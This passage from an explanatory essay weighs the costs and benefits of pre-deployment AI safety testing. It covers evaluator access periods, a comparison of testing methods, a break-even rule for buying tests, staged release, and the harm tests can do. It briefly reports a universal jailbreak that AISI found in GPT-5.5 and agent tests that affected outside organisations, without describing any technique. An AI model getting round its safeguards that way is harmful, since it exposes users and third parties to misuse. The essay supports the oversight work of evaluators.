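Outside testers often get very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists access periods from three working days for AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 to about four weeks for tests of GPT-5 by the evaluation organisation METR. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. A language model compiled the list of access periods from public documents and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

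Evaluators with only brief access to a model may not have time to test a fix. AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

The methods compare roughly as follows, using the illustrative prices for the letter assistant:

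| Method | Money and staff time | Delay | Access needed | Harm the test can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | $6,000 and about ten hours' reading | Days | Ordinary use | Little, if no letter leaves the building |
| Methods that need fewer samples | Less computing, but weeks of engineering | Weeks the first time | Usually the model's internals | Somebody could misuse the altered model |
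| Red-teaming by people | Hundreds or thousands of hours | Weeks to months | Ordinary use, sometimes without safeguards | Distress to testers |
| Scenario analysis | From about ten hours to several months of staff time | Little, if done during design | A description of the product and the people around it | Almost none |
| Replay of past conversations | A system to build, then about the price of direct sampling | Days, once the system exists | Records of real use | Loss of privacy; damage if tools are live |
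| Outside audit | No public price | Days to weeks | Whatever the developer agrees to | Leaks of confidential information |

Replay can cost more per conversation than this, because the model has to read the earlier part of the conversation. At GPT-5.5's price, 10,000 tokens of earlier conversation add 5 cents. OpenAI says that building the system is a one-time cost and that covering more cases afterwards mostly takes more computing, but it doesn't give a price for either.

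### When another test is worth buying

A manager can compare the cost of a test with the loss it might prevent. Another test is worth buying if

chance that it reveals a fixable fault × loss avoided > price + cost of delay

Let us say there is a 10% chance that the letter assistant invents refunds once in 100,000 conversations, and that this would cost $500,000 before anyone noticed. With a grader that catches 90% of failures, 300,000 tests have a 93.3% chance of revealing the fault. The test is then worth up to

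0.10 × 0.933 × $500,000 ≈ $46,600

The test costs $6,000 to run and $500 to review. If it also delays the release by a week, costing another $20,000, the total is $26,500 and the manager should buy it. An agent test at $1.5 million would be far too expensive a way to guard against the same potential loss.

A second test is worth much less. If the first finds nothing, the chance that the fault exists falls from 10% to about 0.7%. Repeating the test would then be worth about $3,500, less than the $6,000 it costs to run. The manager would do better to spend the money on testing different inputs or on a scenario analysis.

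Whether a test is worth buying also depends on whose losses she counts. Contracts often make the client firms pay for bad letters. If the vendor would bear only 10% of the $500,000 loss, the first test is worth $4,660 to it, and it will not buy the test even though the vendor and its clients would gain overall. Clients could fix this by paying part of the test's cost or by making the vendor liable for the losses.

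The test has no value if the manager would release the product whatever the result. She should decide beforehand which result would make her delay the release or pay for a repair.

The rule works best for a failure that somebody has already described and whose cost is fairly predictable. For an unknown failure, the 10% is a guess, and the answer depends on it. Changing it to 2% lowers the value of the test to $9,300, and changing it to 30% raises the value to about $140,000. The chance of detection may also be a guess, and for the pasted threads it is zero if the test doesn't include any.

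A manager who cannot estimate the probability of a fault can instead work out how likely it would have to be for the test to pay for itself. At a total cost of $26,500, the break-even probability is 5.7%. The manager may not know whether the chance is 10% or 20% but still be confident that it is above 5.7%.

This calculation helps less with a catastrophe. If the loss were $1 billion, the test would pay for itself if the fault had more than about a one in 35,000 chance of existing. Nobody can tell by judgement whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in a million, yet the value of the test differs by a factor of 100 between the two. An average is also a poor guide for a firm that one loss would bankrupt. A vendor worth $20 million can't lose more than that, so it will leave out the other $980 million, which falls on other people. For harms of this size, it makes more sense to limit what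 the product may do, such as by requiring a person's signature before it sends a contract, than to try to estimate the probability more precisely.

### Releasing to a few people first

Instead of testing more, a vendor can release the product to a small group, monitor it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The vendor then sees real requests, including the pasted threads that nobody thought to test. This also saves money, because clients already pay for the letters. Grading 300,000 live letters would cost about $1,100, and an agent vendor could avoid most of its $1.5 million bill.

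Staged release doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed to notice a problem. The vendor still needs about 300,000, whether they come from ten clients over three months or from all 200 in four and a half days, and should expect them to produce about three bad letters. But staged release does limit how many more bad letters go out before the vendor learns of one. If that takes two weeks, all 200 clients together will send about nine more, whereas ten clients will probably send one or none.

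Monitoring therefore matters as much as the size of the group. A vendor that grades a sample of letters every night could find the fault sooner than one that waits for complaints, which may not arrive for months. The vendor also has to be able to restore the old version quickly. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this with GPT-4o.

Developers already combine staged release with testing. OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6 during a preview before making it generally available, and Futurum Group describes a phased release of GPT-6 Astra that depended on how much OpenAI trusted the customer. OpenAI also started with stricter safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, which block about ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledged that the safeguards would hinder some harmless users and planned to relax them as it learned more.

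Strict safeguards can cost more than the failures they prevent. If a tenth of the letter assistant's letters mention money and a clerk takes 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals will take almost 1,700 hours a month, or about $83,000 at $50 an hour. That is far too much to spend on preventing 20 mistaken refunds of $40, but reasonable for preventing 20 mistaken contracts of $40,000.

In a staged release, the first users and anyone their work affects bear the risk. Clients can agree to take part, perhaps for a lower price, but the customers who receive the letters usually don't know about the trial. If a vendor always starts with the same ten clients, their customers also bear the risk every time.

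Withdrawing a product prevents further failures but does not repair the harm already done. A firm can correct a wrong date or honour a small refund, but it cannot undo an injury from a gas leak, and a court may hold it to a ruinous contract. A staged release is also unlikely to reveal very rare failures. With ten clients, a contract error that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a month. It would be safer to have a person check letters that contain contract terms before they are sent, when errors can still be corrected.

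### Harm done by the tests

Red-teamers may have to read a great deal of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues say teams need mental health support and procedures that let people stop when necessary. Microsoft's testers have played users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. A budget that assumes eight hours of such work a day is unrealistic. If testers can reasonably do four, the exercise needs twice as many people or twice as many days.

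Automation reduces how much people read, but it can make what remains more distressing. When an automated grader filters 300,000 responses and passes on only the 300 most alarming, the reviewer reads only those all day. Managers can rotate this work and mix in ordinary letters, which also helps them check whether the grader is missing anything. The distress is not a serious concern for business letters, but it would be for a product used in therapy.

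Tests can also harm people outside the company. In 2026, tests of AI agents affected organisations that had no part in them. Simulating the tools, as OpenAI does in its replays, avoids this danger. But a second model may then have to answer each of the hundreds of tool calls in a task, which can make the test more expensive.
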